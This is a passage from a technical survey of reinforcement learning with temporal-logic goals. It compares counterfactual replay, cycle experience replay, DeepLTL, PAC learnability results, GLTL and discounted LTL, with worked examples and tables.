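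With this filter, GenZ-LTL also kept its performance as the number of propositions grew, while every other method got worse. StructLTL was the best of the others with up to nine propositions, but declined sharply after that. However, the filter doesn't suit every environment, and without it GenZ-LTL had lost most of its success rate by eleven propositions. None of the six methods could both plan beyond the current subgoal and handle many propositions without such a filter.

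## How do agents learn when the reward comes so rarely?

An agent that maximises the visit-based return gets a reward only when it completes a lap. Until it first does so by chance, no action looks better than any other. Suppose an untrained agent reaches red in one episode out of 100, and goes on to yellow in one out of 100 of those. It would then complete a lap in one episode out of 10,000. With four zones instead of two, at the same odds for each, it would complete a lap in one episode out of 100 million.

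*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) shows that rare reward can keep an agent from learning even in a small world. On a 9 × 9 grid, the agent had to visit coloured cells in a given order while avoiding walls and bombs. On a 15 × 9 grid, it also had to deal with a moving enemy. When the only reward came at the end of a successful episode, Q-learning found a satisfying policy in none of 28 runs on the first grid and none of 11 on the second, even in checks of up to two million episodes. A more generous reward, described below, led to a satisfying policy in every run, so the tasks were possible.

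### Pretending to be at another stage

Voloshin and colleagues get more out of each step with a method called counterfactual replay. The designer knows the automaton completely, and where an action takes the agent in the environment doesn't depend on the automaton's state. One real step therefore shows what would have happened at every stage of the task. For Q-learning, the procedure is as follows. Whenever the agent takes action a in place s and arrives in s′:

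1. Go through every automaton state b, whichever one the agent was really in.
2. Look up the state b′ to which the label of s′ would have moved the automaton from b.
3. Store the experience "action a led from (s, b) to (s′, b′)", with a reward of 1 if b′ is accepting and 0 otherwise.
4. For every jump available in b, store another experience in which the agent stays in s and only the automaton moves.

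In the yellow-red-blue automaton from the first section, an agent that wanders into yellow while red is due earns nothing for the real step. But one of the stored copies starts from state 0, where yellow is due, and earns 1. The agent can therefore learn the last leg of the lap without ever having completed the first. Once it values state 0, a step into red from state 2 becomes valuable too, and the agent learns the lap backwards, one leg at a time. If it reaches yellow by accident in one episode out of 100, it now gets its first useful reward after about 100 episodes instead of 10,000.

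The copies introduce no error, since each has exactly the right probabilities for its stage. But they contain no information about places the agent hasn't been. If the agent never reaches yellow, no relabelled step earns a reward.

Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of learning a value for each action, need a different version. They use the sum of all later rewards in a run, so they need whole runs rather than separate steps. Voloshin and colleagues keep the run's places and actions, restart the automaton in each of its states, and recompute the stages from there. They then add a copy of the run for every point at which the agent could have jumped, and repeat this until no new copies appear. For FG y, a 20-step run becomes more than 20 runs, most of which differ only in when the agent commits to staying in yellow.

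This version has a weaker justification because the agent in a copied run chose its actions for its actual stage, and the policy might choose differently at the imagined stage. The guarantee for eventual discounting concerns the objective, so it doesn't cover this mismatch.

Voloshin and colleagues tested both versions, with ten training runs for each task. The policy-gradient algorithm was PPO, a widely used standard method.

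| World | Goal | Algorithm | Steps per episode | Clear gain from replay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 grid | cycle between two areas, avoid a third | Q-learning | 100 | yes |
| 5 × 8 Pacman grid | reach the food, never meet the ghost | Q-learning | 100 | yes |
| Continuous plane | reach yellow and stay | both | 20 | yes |
| Continuous plane | cycle between yellow and red, avoid blue | both | 50 | yes |
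| Driving simulator | keep circling the track without crashing | PPO | 500 | no |

The baseline was the same method without replay, so these results are evidence for replay, not for eventual discounting. Most of the worlds couldn't have tested eventual discounting anyway, because only the Pacman world, where the ghost sometimes moves at random, involves chance. In the others, a fixed plan either always succeeds or always fails, so the agent never has to choose between a safe plan and a faster but riskier one.

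Voloshin and colleagues also didn't measure satisfaction probability in the continuous worlds, and they call doing so an open problem. They looked at the paths of the final policies and judged that the agents were doing the task. Replay also helped in the finite worlds of Shao and Kwiatkowska, where a model checker calculated the exact probabilities, so the case for replay doesn't rest on judging paths by eye alone.

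### Partial credit

The more generous reward in Bacchiani's experiments adds a bonus when the agent gets closer to satisfying the formula and subtracts it when the agent moves away. Over a whole episode these changes cancel, leaving only a difference between the last state and the first. The total return is a constant plus a positive multiple of the probability of satisfying the formula, so the best policies stay the same. On the two grids where the rare reward had failed, this one produced a satisfying policy within 3,000 episodes in all 28 runs on one and all 11 on the other.

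That argument needs a last step, which a patrol doesn't have. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to give partial credit in endless tasks. Before training, a search through the automaton lists every direct path from the start to an accepting state and from one accepting visit to the next. Each path's reward is split equally among its transitions, so each transition in a path of three gives 1/3, and a completed lap always gives 1 in total.

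The designer doesn't know which paths through the automaton are possible in the environment. Suppose the agent has to keep visiting red, green and yellow zones. The automaton allows it to visit all three at once, or red first and then the other two together, or one after another. If the zones don't overlap, the agent can only visit them one after another. The method therefore assigns rewards only after the agent has made an accepting visit or the episode has ended, using whichever path gives the most credit. In an example from Shah and colleagues, the agent reaches red, then green, and then the episode ends. The three paths would give total rewards of 0, 1/2 and 2/3, so the agent receives 1/3 for red and 1/3 for green.

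The agent gets a reward for each transition only once per lap. Otherwise it could collect rewards forever by repeating a loop in the automaton that contains part of a lap but no accepting state.

Partial credit rewards some failing runs, but only slightly. A failing run with N accepting visits earns at most what a run with N + 1 visits earned under the old reward. At γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches red and green and then gets stuck has a scaled value of 0.0067, compared with 1 for an endless patrol. Shah and colleagues prove that the best policy under the new reward is still nearly optimal if there is a limit on how late failing runs make their last accepting visit and γ is high enough for that limit.

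Goals with few stages leave little room for partial credit. FG y, for example, gives none before the agent reaches yellow. If the designer can measure how far the agent is from each zone, the method can also reward the agent for getting closer to the next one. Applying such a measure to the whole formula works badly because it gives a single number for the entire run, and that number is nearly the same whether the agent completes the task once or three times.

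Hindsight experience replay also helps when reward is rare. When the agent misses its target, the learner stores the run again as if the place it reached had been the target. The agent can learn from this before its first success because hindsight replay changes the task itself, whereas counterfactual replay changes the stage of the task. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods for robots with continuous movements. It writes goals as formulas over coordinates, such as being within a distance r of a box at a given position, so that the learner has a position to replace, which a named zone like "yellow" wouldn't provide. The paper reports that hindsight replay was essential for its more complex goals. Its logic covers only finite runs, so the evidence doesn't extend to patrols.

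### When another reward is easier to earn

Rare rewards are a bigger problem if the agent can earn something else in the meantime. Designers often want a robot to patrol and also to save energy or collect something on the way. Shah and colleagues maximise

(discounted return from the other reward) + λ · (visit-based return)

If the best policies beat all others by at least ε on the second term, a large enough λ makes the agent prioritize the formula and use the other reward only to break ties. For a reward between 0 and 1 per step and γ = 0.99, any λ above 100/ε is enough. The designer doesn't know ε, and with infinitely many policies there may be no such gap, so Shah and colleagues choose λ by trial.

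They compared their method with counterfactual replay in three continuous worlds. The first was a plane where the agent had to keep visiting three zones while avoiding a fourth, and small bonus areas offered the other reward. In the second, a simulated robot had to keep visiting four coloured zones and lost reward in hazard areas. In the third, it had to keep pressing two buttons without touching moving obstacles, again with bonus areas nearby. The table gives the average number of accepting visits per run.

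| Method | Plane | Coloured zones | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle experience replay | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Counterfactual replay | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Counterfactual replay, trained on the formula alone | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The agents with counterfactual replay learned to collect bonuses and ignore the formula. In the plane, they earned 103 from the other reward, compared with 45 for cycle experience replay. The objective still rewarded the patrol, so it didn't cause this behavior. The agents found the bonuses first and never completed a lap, so they had no chance to learn from one.

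The size of the advantage is less certain. In the second and third worlds, cycle experience replay also measured distances to the next zone or button, which counterfactual replay did not. Distances alone can't explain the result, because two older methods that apply distance measures to the whole formula made no accepting visits there, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the distances from that of the replay method. The plane gives a cleaner test, where cycle experience replay made 2.2 accepting visits with the other reward removed, compared with 0.8 for counterfactual replay. On the easier yellow-red-blue goal, also without the other reward, both methods learned the task, but cycle experience replay learned faster.

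The choice of λ mattered a great deal up to a point. In the plane, raising λ from 100 to 300 increased accepting visits from 0 to 2.0. Raising it further to 400 increased them to 2.1 and reduced the other reward only slightly.

Two visits are also weak evidence that an agent will keep meeting a goal forever. In one run with counterfactual replay, the agent made an accepting visit by completing a lap, but then turned back without making any obvious progress towards the next one, so it hadn't learned to patrol.

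### Training only on short tasks

*DeepLTL*, Jackermeier and Abate's method, trains one policy that can follow many formulas, including ones it wasn't trained on. It avoids the rare reward by never training on the endless task.

During training, the agent receives short random sequences of instructions, each stating what to reach next and what to avoid on the way. It earns 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for touching something it should have avoided. The sequences get longer and more complicated as the agent improves. After training, when someone supplies a formula, a search through its automaton finds the paths that lead into an accepting cycle. Each path is turned into a sequence of the same kind, with the cycle repeated a fixed number of times. The agent follows the sequence with the highest learned value until the automaton changes state, and then chooses again.

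This works far beyond the training tasks. In a 7 × 7 grid of letters, an agent trained on sequences of at most three steps completed sequences of twelve letters 98% of the time. On six recurring goals in three worlds, the agent completed more rounds per episode than GCRL-LTL, the one earlier method that could handle such goals. The averages ranged from 1.7 rounds versus GCRL-LTL's 1.3, with three zones to visit and a fourth to avoid, to 17.8 versus 6.7 in the letter grid. When the goal was to reach a blue zone and stay there, the agent stayed for 563 steps on average and GCRL-LTL for 266. GCRL-LTL has no way to decide when to commit to staying, so Jackermeier and Abate made it commit when it first entered the zone, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

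The average number of rounds is an awkward measure for this kind of goal because it combines speed and reliability. An agent that completes twelve rounds in half of its episodes and crashes immediately in the rest averages six, the same as an agent that completes six rounds every time. The average can therefore rise because laps get faster or failures get rarer, and it can rise even when failures become more common if laps get fast enough.

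In a separate safety test, Jackermeier and Abate placed the zones so that an agent had to choose between green and yellow as its first target, then reach a magenta zone. Only the route to yellow was safe from a forbidden blue zone. *DeepLTL* completed the task in 79.6% of episodes, LTL2Action in 50.2% and GCRL-LTL in 9.2%. GCRL-LTL chose its target before taking the blue zone into account. Jackermeier and Abate designed this one layout to expose that weakness, so the figures are better evidence that the weakness exists than of how often it would matter.

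All these results use ordinary discounting, with γ set to 0.94 in the letter grid. At that value, a plan with a 0.54 chance of success has a higher return than one that is certain to succeed but takes ten steps longer. The agent still succeeded on 97% to 100% of the complex tasks there, which suggests that faster but riskier plans rarely had the higher return in that grid. Jackermeier and Abate explain how to train the same policy with eventual discounting by marking which steps of a sequence lead to accepting states, but they leave the experiment to future work.

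### Does a satisfied formula show that the task was done?

A formula can be true for a reason the designer didn't intend. A robot that responds to every alarm satisfies "Whenever the alarm sounds, eventually respond", but so does a robot that never encounters an alarm. Logicians call the second case vacuous satisfaction.

Bacchiani measures how often this happens in trained policies. In a grid called FrozenLake, an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and if it ever steps on a certain square, it must later visit a reset square:

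F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. One crosses the "act" square and then the reset square. The other avoids "act", so the last clause requires nothing of it. To tell them apart, Bacchiani checks whether a successful run would still satisfy the formula if "reset" could never be true. The second route would, which shows that it satisfied the last clause without needing to reset.

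Both routes satisfy the formula and earn the same task reward, but the training method influenced which one the agent learned. Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each kind of reward and compared every policy with others of nearly equal success and task reward. Relative to those others, agents rewarded only at the end were more likely to leave the reset clause unused, by 0.24 on average, while agents given step-by-step bonuses were less likely to, by 0.17. The two rewards have the same best policies, so a remedy for rare rewards can change what the agent does without changing the objective.

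In a taxi task, every trained agent avoided the situation that would have required a maintenance visit, whatever the reward. Each run satisfied the formula, but none showed whether the taxi would go for maintenance when it needed to.

Bacchiani proves that weakening a clause, retraining and comparing the results can be a misleading test of whether the clause influenced training. Any policy that is certain to satisfy the original formula is also certain to satisfy the weaker one. If such a policy exists, it is optimal in both experiments, and any difference in results may only reflect how the learner chose among equally good policies. A better test uses two mutually exclusive goals. When one group of agents had to visit the "act" square and another had to avoid it, all 50 agents in each group learned their group's goal.

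The audit covers only episodes of fixed length in small worlds, where Bacchiani could compute the scores exactly, but endless goals have the same weakness. One of the goals in Jackermeier and Abate's tests was

G((green ∨ yellow) → F blue) ∧ FG(green ∨ magenta)

An agent can satisfy this goal by driving straight to a magenta zone and staying there, without ever entering green or yellow. The published score for this goal is the number of steps the agent stayed in its final zone, so readers can't tell from it whether the agent ever had to return to blue.

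Avoiding the trigger may be good behaviour, since a robot that sets off no alarms is usually better than one that sets them off and responds. But the alarm may eventually sound anyway, so Bacchiani recommends preferring policies that have exercised the clause and adding test scenarios that force the trigger. If the designer wants the agent to reach the trigger as part of the task, the formula must also require it, for example by adding F act.

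## Can such goals be learned with guarantees, or should the goal itself be discounted?

Most of the remedies so far guarantee only that the agent ends up with the right policy if a discount factor is high enough or training lasts long enough, and nobody can tell in advance what "enough" is. A designer would rather have a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. The designer picks an error ε and a failure probability δ, and the theory gives a number of samples after which the learned policy is within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ.

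Discounted returns allow PAC guarantees in every finite environment, but goals that concern an unending future allow them only if the designer knows something about the transition probabilities. Some researchers therefore look for the minimum knowledge needed, and others change the goal.

### A tiny error can ruin the best plan

In the example from Alur and colleagues in the fourth section, waiting is certain to keep the agent safe in the sealed room, but in the leaky room it eventually fails with certainty, however small the leak. Planning with a model that is wrong by one part in a billion can therefore produce a plan that has probability 0 of satisfying the goal.

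How much the agent loses depends on which mistake it makes. If it mistakes the leaky room for the sealed one, it waits and fails, but it loses almost nothing because jumping would hardly ever have succeeded either. The loss is much larger if it mistakes the sealed room for the leaky one, because it then jumps into the forbidden region when waiting would certainly have succeeded.

In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017), Littman, Topcu and colleagues describe an agent whose goal is to stay in a good state forever. It has two actions, each of which may have a small chance of moving it out of that state. If only one action is perfectly reliable, always taking it satisfies the goal with probability 1, while always taking the other satisfies it with probability 0. To choose correctly, the agent has to know whether an action's probability of keeping it in the good state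 is exactly 1 or only very close to 1, and no finite amount of data can settle that. Littman and colleagues conclude that LTL is "too unforgiving" for learning.

The discounted return has no such jump. Suppose the agent earns 1 for every step in the good state and γ is 0.99. A perfectly reliable action then returns 100, and one that fails once in a million steps returns 99.99, so confusing them hardly matters. More generally, the simulation lemma shows that for any ε, a sufficiently accurate model of the environment yields a policy whose discounted return is within ε of the best.

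This robustness has the same cause as some of the ranking errors in earlier sections. The discounted return is insensitive to rare events because it gives little weight to the distant future, where they eventually happen. That is also why the fast loop in the third section looked attractive although it was certain to crash.

### Two environments that look the same

Yang and colleagues proved that, when the learner knows nothing about the transition probabilities, an LTL goal allows a PAC guarantee if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether the goal is met. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no such guarantee is possible for safety and reachability goals in general.

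The proof uses two environments. In both, the agent starts in a waiting state with two actions. In the first, action 1 leads to the target with probability p, and action 2 leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in the waiting state. In the second, the actions swap roles. The goal is to reach the target, and in each environment the agent can do so with probability 1 by repeating the correct action.

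1. Until the agent leaves the waiting state for the first time, both environments produce the same observations.
2. After N attempts, the agent has seen nothing else with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ.
3. In that case, the learner can't tell the environments apart. Any policy's chances of success in the two add up to 1, so no policy is nearly optimal in both. In at least one of them, the learner gets it wrong at least half the time.
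4. The learner's failure probability there is at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. To bring this down to δ, it needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.05, this is about 2,300 samples if p is 0.001, and 2.3 million if p is 0.000001. Since p can be as small as we like, no number of samples is enough for every environment. Better exploration wouldn't help, because the learner in the proof can already query a simulator for any state and action.

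Other goals need only different labels on the same states. For GF y, "visit yellow infinitely often", the waiting state and the target are coloured yellow and the dead end is not, so a run fulfils the goal exactly when it ends up in the target. This works because a run can still fail however long it has stayed in yellow. Yang and colleagues show that every formula outside the finitary class has an infinite run like this, whose outcome could still be reversed after any number of steps. For finitary goals, they turn the formula into a sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps, for which PAC algorithms already existed.

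Yang and colleagues also tested the learning methods of Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their respective colleagues. In the two-environment problem, they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 in five steps, trained on between 10 and 100,000 samples, and repeated the training until they had a precise estimate of how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best. For Bozkurt and colleagues' method, this frequency rose from 0 to 1 as the samples increased, but the rise took more samples with each smaller p. The other methods and a second environment, adapted from Sadigh and colleagues' grid, gave similar results. Yang and colleagues describe the growth in required samples as exponential. But they reduced p by a constant factor at each step, so growth in proportion to 1/p, as in their bound, would look much the same.

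They conjecture that objectives with an adjustable parameter, such as those of Hahn and colleagues and of Bozkurt and colleagues, become PAC-learnable once the designer fixes the parameter. The conjecture holds for Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme, where both discount factors are below 1. Alur and colleagues show how to merge two such factors into one by ending the run with a small probability in states with the lower factor, so the usual theory of discounted reward applies.

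The conjecture fails for schemes that don't discount waiting. Let the target in the two environments be an accepting state where the agent stays forever. Under eventual discounting, or Hahn and colleagues' final state, a policy's scaled value is exactly its probability of reaching the target, for any value of the parameter, so the proof above applies unchanged. Discounting visits instead of time corrects many rankings, but it loses the PAC guarantee that ordinary discounting provides.

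### What does knowledge of the environment buy?

The impossibility result rules out a single number that covers all environments with the same number of states and actions. In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) argue that these two counts don't fully capture how complex an environment is, so they add a third quantity, the ε-recurrence time T.

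Under a fixed policy that depends only on the current product state, a run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. T is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run has visited every state in such a set twice. By then, the loop the agent has seen is very probably the one it will stay in. An environment's T is the largest such time over all deterministic policies of this kind. In the two environments above, with p = 0.001 and ε = 0.05, T is about 3,000 steps.

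Knowing T solves the problem, raised in the first section, that no finite run can confirm a recurring goal. To test a fixed policy, the designer can run 738 trials of T steps each and check whether the loop at the end of each trial contains an accepting state. With ε = 0.05, the share of successful trials is within 0.1 of the true probability that the policy satisfies the goal, with 95% confidence.

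Perez and colleagues' algorithm builds a model of the environment and counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. Until an action's count reaches a threshold, the action leads straight to success in the model, so the agent plans to try it. The agent follows its plan for T steps, updates the model, returns to the start and plans again. The algorithm stops when the plan can no longer reach any action below the threshold within T steps. With high probability, the final policy is within 6ε of the best.

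A designer who doesn't know T can calculate an upper bound on it from the smallest positive transition probability, but the bound can be very large. With ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, it is about 600 billion steps.

The other two bounds assume a simulator that the learner can query for any state and action. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022), an earlier paper by Voloshin with other colleagues, treats a harder problem, in which the agent should find a low-cost policy among those most likely to satisfy the formula. Wagner and colleagues improved on its bound for recurring goals with the sixth section's result of 1/p + B/ε² samples for each state and action, where p is the smallest positive transition probability inside an end component and B is the longest expected time for a policy to settle.

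The table compares the three, using the forms Wagner and colleagues give. S and A are the numbers of product states and actions, and p_min is the smallest positive transition probability. The example has S = 10, A = 2, ε = 0.1, B = 100, T = 10,000 and p = p_min = 0.0001. All figures ignore constants and logarithms.

| Result | Source of data | Total samples | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | runs from the start | S³ · A · T³ / ε⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
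| *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* | simulator | S · A · (1/p_min + S² · B / ε⁴) | 2 × 10⁹ |
| Wagner and colleagues | simulator | S · A · (1/p + B/ε²) | 4 × 10⁵ |

The first row isn't directly comparable with the others, because an agent without a simulator has to travel to each state before it can learn anything there. The large numbers for the first two algorithms are upper bounds, so those algorithms may need fewer samples. Only Wagner and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound.

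The ignored logarithms also matter. Wagner and colleagues' algorithm must first identify the end components, and in the example their formula for this step requires about 83,000 samples per state and action for 95% confidence. Almost all of these are needed to find the rare transitions that hold a component together. Detecting the actions that lead out of a component takes only about 600, because a rare exit already makes B large. If an action leaves a loop once in a million steps, some policy takes about a million steps to settle, so B is at least that large.

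For comparison, learning a discounted return takes on the order of 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples for each state and action. At γ = 0.99 and an error of 10, a tenth of the highest possible return, this is 10,000 samples. Wagner and colleagues need 20,000 in the example, so a recurring goal isn't necessarily much harder to learn. But the discounted figure holds for any transition probabilities, while theirs doubles to 40,000 if p and B are twice as unfavourable.

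A designer may know only a range for each probability. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) studies plans that maximise the satisfaction probability in the worst case, and shows that finding them is equivalent to playing a game against an opponent who picks the probabilities. Such planning can't remove the fragility, though. If the room's leak probability may lie anywhere between 0 and 0.001, waiting and jumping are both certain to fail in the worst case, so both score 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer either.

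### Operators that expire

The opposite response keeps the temporal operators but weakens them so that tiny probabilities no longer matter. In geometric LTL (GLTL), Littman and colleagues give every operator a random lifetime, with probability 1 − μ of expiring at each step. "Always g" is satisfied if it expires before g fails, and "eventually g" fails if it expires before g comes true.

Suppose an action has probability h of leading out of the good state at each step. The probability of satisfying "always good" is then

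(1 − μ) / (1 − μ(1 − h))

(The paper prints the denominator as 1 − μ + h, but its own rules give the formula above. The difference is small when μ is close to 1.) At μ = 0.9, a perfectly reliable action scores 1, and one that fails once in a thousand steps scores 0.991. An error in estimating h changes the score by at most nine times that error, so the agent can learn a nearly best action from limited data.

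The formula also equals (1 − μ) times the discounted return of an agent that earns 1 per safe step, with μ as the discount factor. For a single "always", GLTL is therefore equivalent to ordinary discounting. GLTL adds a way to translate whole temporal-logic formulas into small state machines that track what has happened.

An example from Littman and colleagues shows why the memory helps. One route to a goal passes through a bad state for one step. The other avoids bad states with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the agent gets stuck in one forever. The designer wants the agent to reach the goal without touching a bad state, so the second route is better for any p below 1. With γ = 0.8, a reward of 1 for the goal and a penalty for each step in a bad state, the agent takes the second route at p = 0.1 if the penalty is above 0.16. At p = 0.3, no penalty works, because getting stuck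 adds up to a much larger penalty than a single bad step. In GLTL, the formula "no bad state until the goal" gives the first route a score of 0 and the second a positive score for every p below 1. A hand-written reward could do the same by penalizing only the first violation, as the third section noted, but GLTL derives this from the formula.

### Scoring how well a run satisfies the formula

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* criticises GLTL because its meaning is unclear when one operator contains another. Discounted LTL, a logic by Almagor, Boker and Kupferman that the paper adapts for learning, has no random expiry. It gives every infinite run a score between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises the expected score. Each temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1:

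- "Eventually a" scores λⁿ if a first holds at step n, and 0 if it never does.
- "Always a" scores 1 − λⁿ if a first fails at step n, and 1 if it never does.
- "Next φ" scores λ times the score of φ from the next step on.
- "Not φ" scores 1 minus the score of φ.
- "φ and ψ" takes the lower of the two scores, and "φ or ψ" the higher.

Discounted LTL and GLTL give the same value for a single "always" or "eventually", but not for combinations. If a run reaches both a and b at step 50 and the factor is 0.99, then "eventually a and eventually b" scores 0.61 in discounted LTL but 0.37 in GLTL, because GLTL's two operators expire independently and neither may expire before step 50.

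If all the operators in a formula share one λ, the paper constructs a reward machine whose discounted return equals the formula's score on every run. For "eventually a", the machine gives a reward of 0 until a first holds and 1 − λ at every step afterwards, so the discounted return is λⁿ. For "not φ", the construction replaces each reward c with (1 − λ) − c.

The construction for "or" is more complex. The new machine runs the machines for both parts side by side and gives just enough reward to keep its total equal to the larger of their totals. After n steps, each part can add at most λⁿ to its total, so a part that is behind by more than λⁿ can never catch up, and the new machine drops it. "Eventually φ" is an infinite "or" (φ now, φ one step later, and so on), and dropping copies by the same rule leaves the machine with finitely many memory states.

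With this machine, any standard algorithm for discounted reward can learn the goal, and the usual PAC guarantees apply. This doesn't contradict Alur and colleagues' theorem that no discounted reward works everywhere, because the score isn't the probability of satisfying the goal.

A PAC algorithm still exists if the operators have different discount factors. The first T steps determine a run's score to within ε if T is at least log ε / log λ for the largest λ in the formula, which is 230 steps for λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1. The algorithm searches for the best policy over T steps and stores the complete sequence of labels. With three separate coloured zones there are four possible labels at each step, so 230 steps allow about 10¹³⁸ sequences. That is too many for anyone to run the algorithm as it stands, so the proof shows only that a guarantee is possible.

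Policies for discounted LTL may also need more memory than policies for ordinary LTL, which only need to track the automaton's state. For example, "always a, and eventually not a" is a contradiction in ordinary LTL, but discounting gives it a score that depends on timing. If an agent is in an a-state and can leave permanently, leaving after k steps scores the lower of 1 − λᵏ and λᵏ, so the best time to leave is when λᵏ is about one half. The agent therefore has to count to 69 at λ = 0.99, and to 693 at λ = 0.999.

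With unequal discount factors, finite memory may not be enough. In the paper's example, the agent waits for a random number of steps, enters an a-state, and then decides how long to stay there before moving permanently to a b-state. The goal is "eventually always a" and "eventually b", with a factor λ₁ for the first "eventually" and a larger factor λ₂ for the other two operators. With λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.99, the agent should stay for about 74 steps if it waited for 1 step, 127 if it waited for 10, and 475 if it waited for 50. Because the wait has no upper limit, the agent would need an unbounded counter.

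### A patrol that loses to a run that stops

Discounted LTL favors early success and late failure, so it can score a failing run above a successful one. For example, the score for the patrol goal "always eventually yellow" is 1 minus the largest weight of any gap in visits to yellow. A gap of m steps that starts at step n has weight λⁿ(1 − λᵐ), and one that never ends has weight λⁿ.

Let λ be 0.99. A robot that visits yellow at the start and then every 40 steps, forever, scores 0.68. A robot that stays in yellow for 120 steps and then never returns scores 0.70, even though it breaks the goal with certainty.

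Raising λ to 0.999 corrects this case, with scores of 0.96 and 0.11. As λ approaches 1, the score of any patrol with a bounded lap length approaches 1, and the score of any run whose visits stop approaches 0. This is an advantage over a plain discounted reward for each visit, which favors frequent visits at every γ. But at λ = 0.999, a run that stays in yellow for 3,300 steps and then stops still scores higher than the 40-step patrol, so the designer again has to choose a factor that suits the environment. A higher λ also slows learning, because the score then depends on about 2,300 steps instead of 230.

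### Goals with a last step

The designer can also avoid the impossibility result by giving the goal a time limit. *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) specifies robot missions in bounded LTL, which attaches a window of time steps to "until", so that something must happen between, say, step 10 and step 50. These formulas are finitary, so Yang and colleagues' theorem guarantees that an agent can learn them. The 2022 paper also allows "co-safe" formulas, which a finite run can confirm but which aren't necessarily finitary. For example, "eventually reach the target" is co-safe, but it has no deadline, so it can't be learned with a PAC guarantee.

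Ordinary LTL can express a time limit only clumsily. "Stay in yellow for 100 steps" becomes a conjunction of 100 terms, so special languages for finite goals are more practical. The most popular is LTLf, which applies the same operators as LTL to runs that end. But *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* points out that on a run with a last step, "always eventually yellow" and "eventually always yellow" both mean only that the agent is in yellow at that step. A robot could satisfy either one by staying out of yellow until the last step.

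To keep the patrol meaningful, the designer has to write the laps into the formula, for example "for the next 10,000 steps, reach yellow at least once in every 50". This goal doesn't cover anything after step 10,000, so a run still satisfies the formula even if a shortcut in the last lap wrecks the robot one step after the deadline.

### Which assumption is easier to defend?

Perez and colleagues object to discounted logics because their meaning differs significantly from that of LTL, and the patrol example supports this. But satisfaction probability can fail to separate good policies from bad ones. Every policy in the slippery corridor of the first section has satisfaction probability 0, so a robot that will probably run for years before it slides into blue scores no higher than one that drives into blue at once. Discounted LTL does distinguish them. At λ = 0.99, "always not blue" scores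 0.99 if the risk of sliding into blue is 0.0001 per step, 0.50 if it is 0.01, and almost nothing if the robot drives straight in. Someone who has to operate the robot would surely rank them the same way.

Both approaches require the designer to choose a number. One needs a lower bound on the transition probabilities. If a true probability is below that bound, the guarantee no longer holds, and the learner may give no sign of it. The other needs a discount factor or a deadline, which is part of the goal itself, so the guarantee holds whatever value the designer chooses, but the goal may be the wrong one. For example, at λ = 0.99, a disaster that is certain to happen at step 1,000 lowers the score of "always safe" by only 0.00004.

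A designer who has a simulator and sound bounds on p and B therefore has little reason to discount the goal, unless every policy is certain to fail eventually. Without such knowledge, the designer needs a discounted or time-limited goal to get any PAC guarantee, and should check what the chosen discount factor or deadline leaves out.
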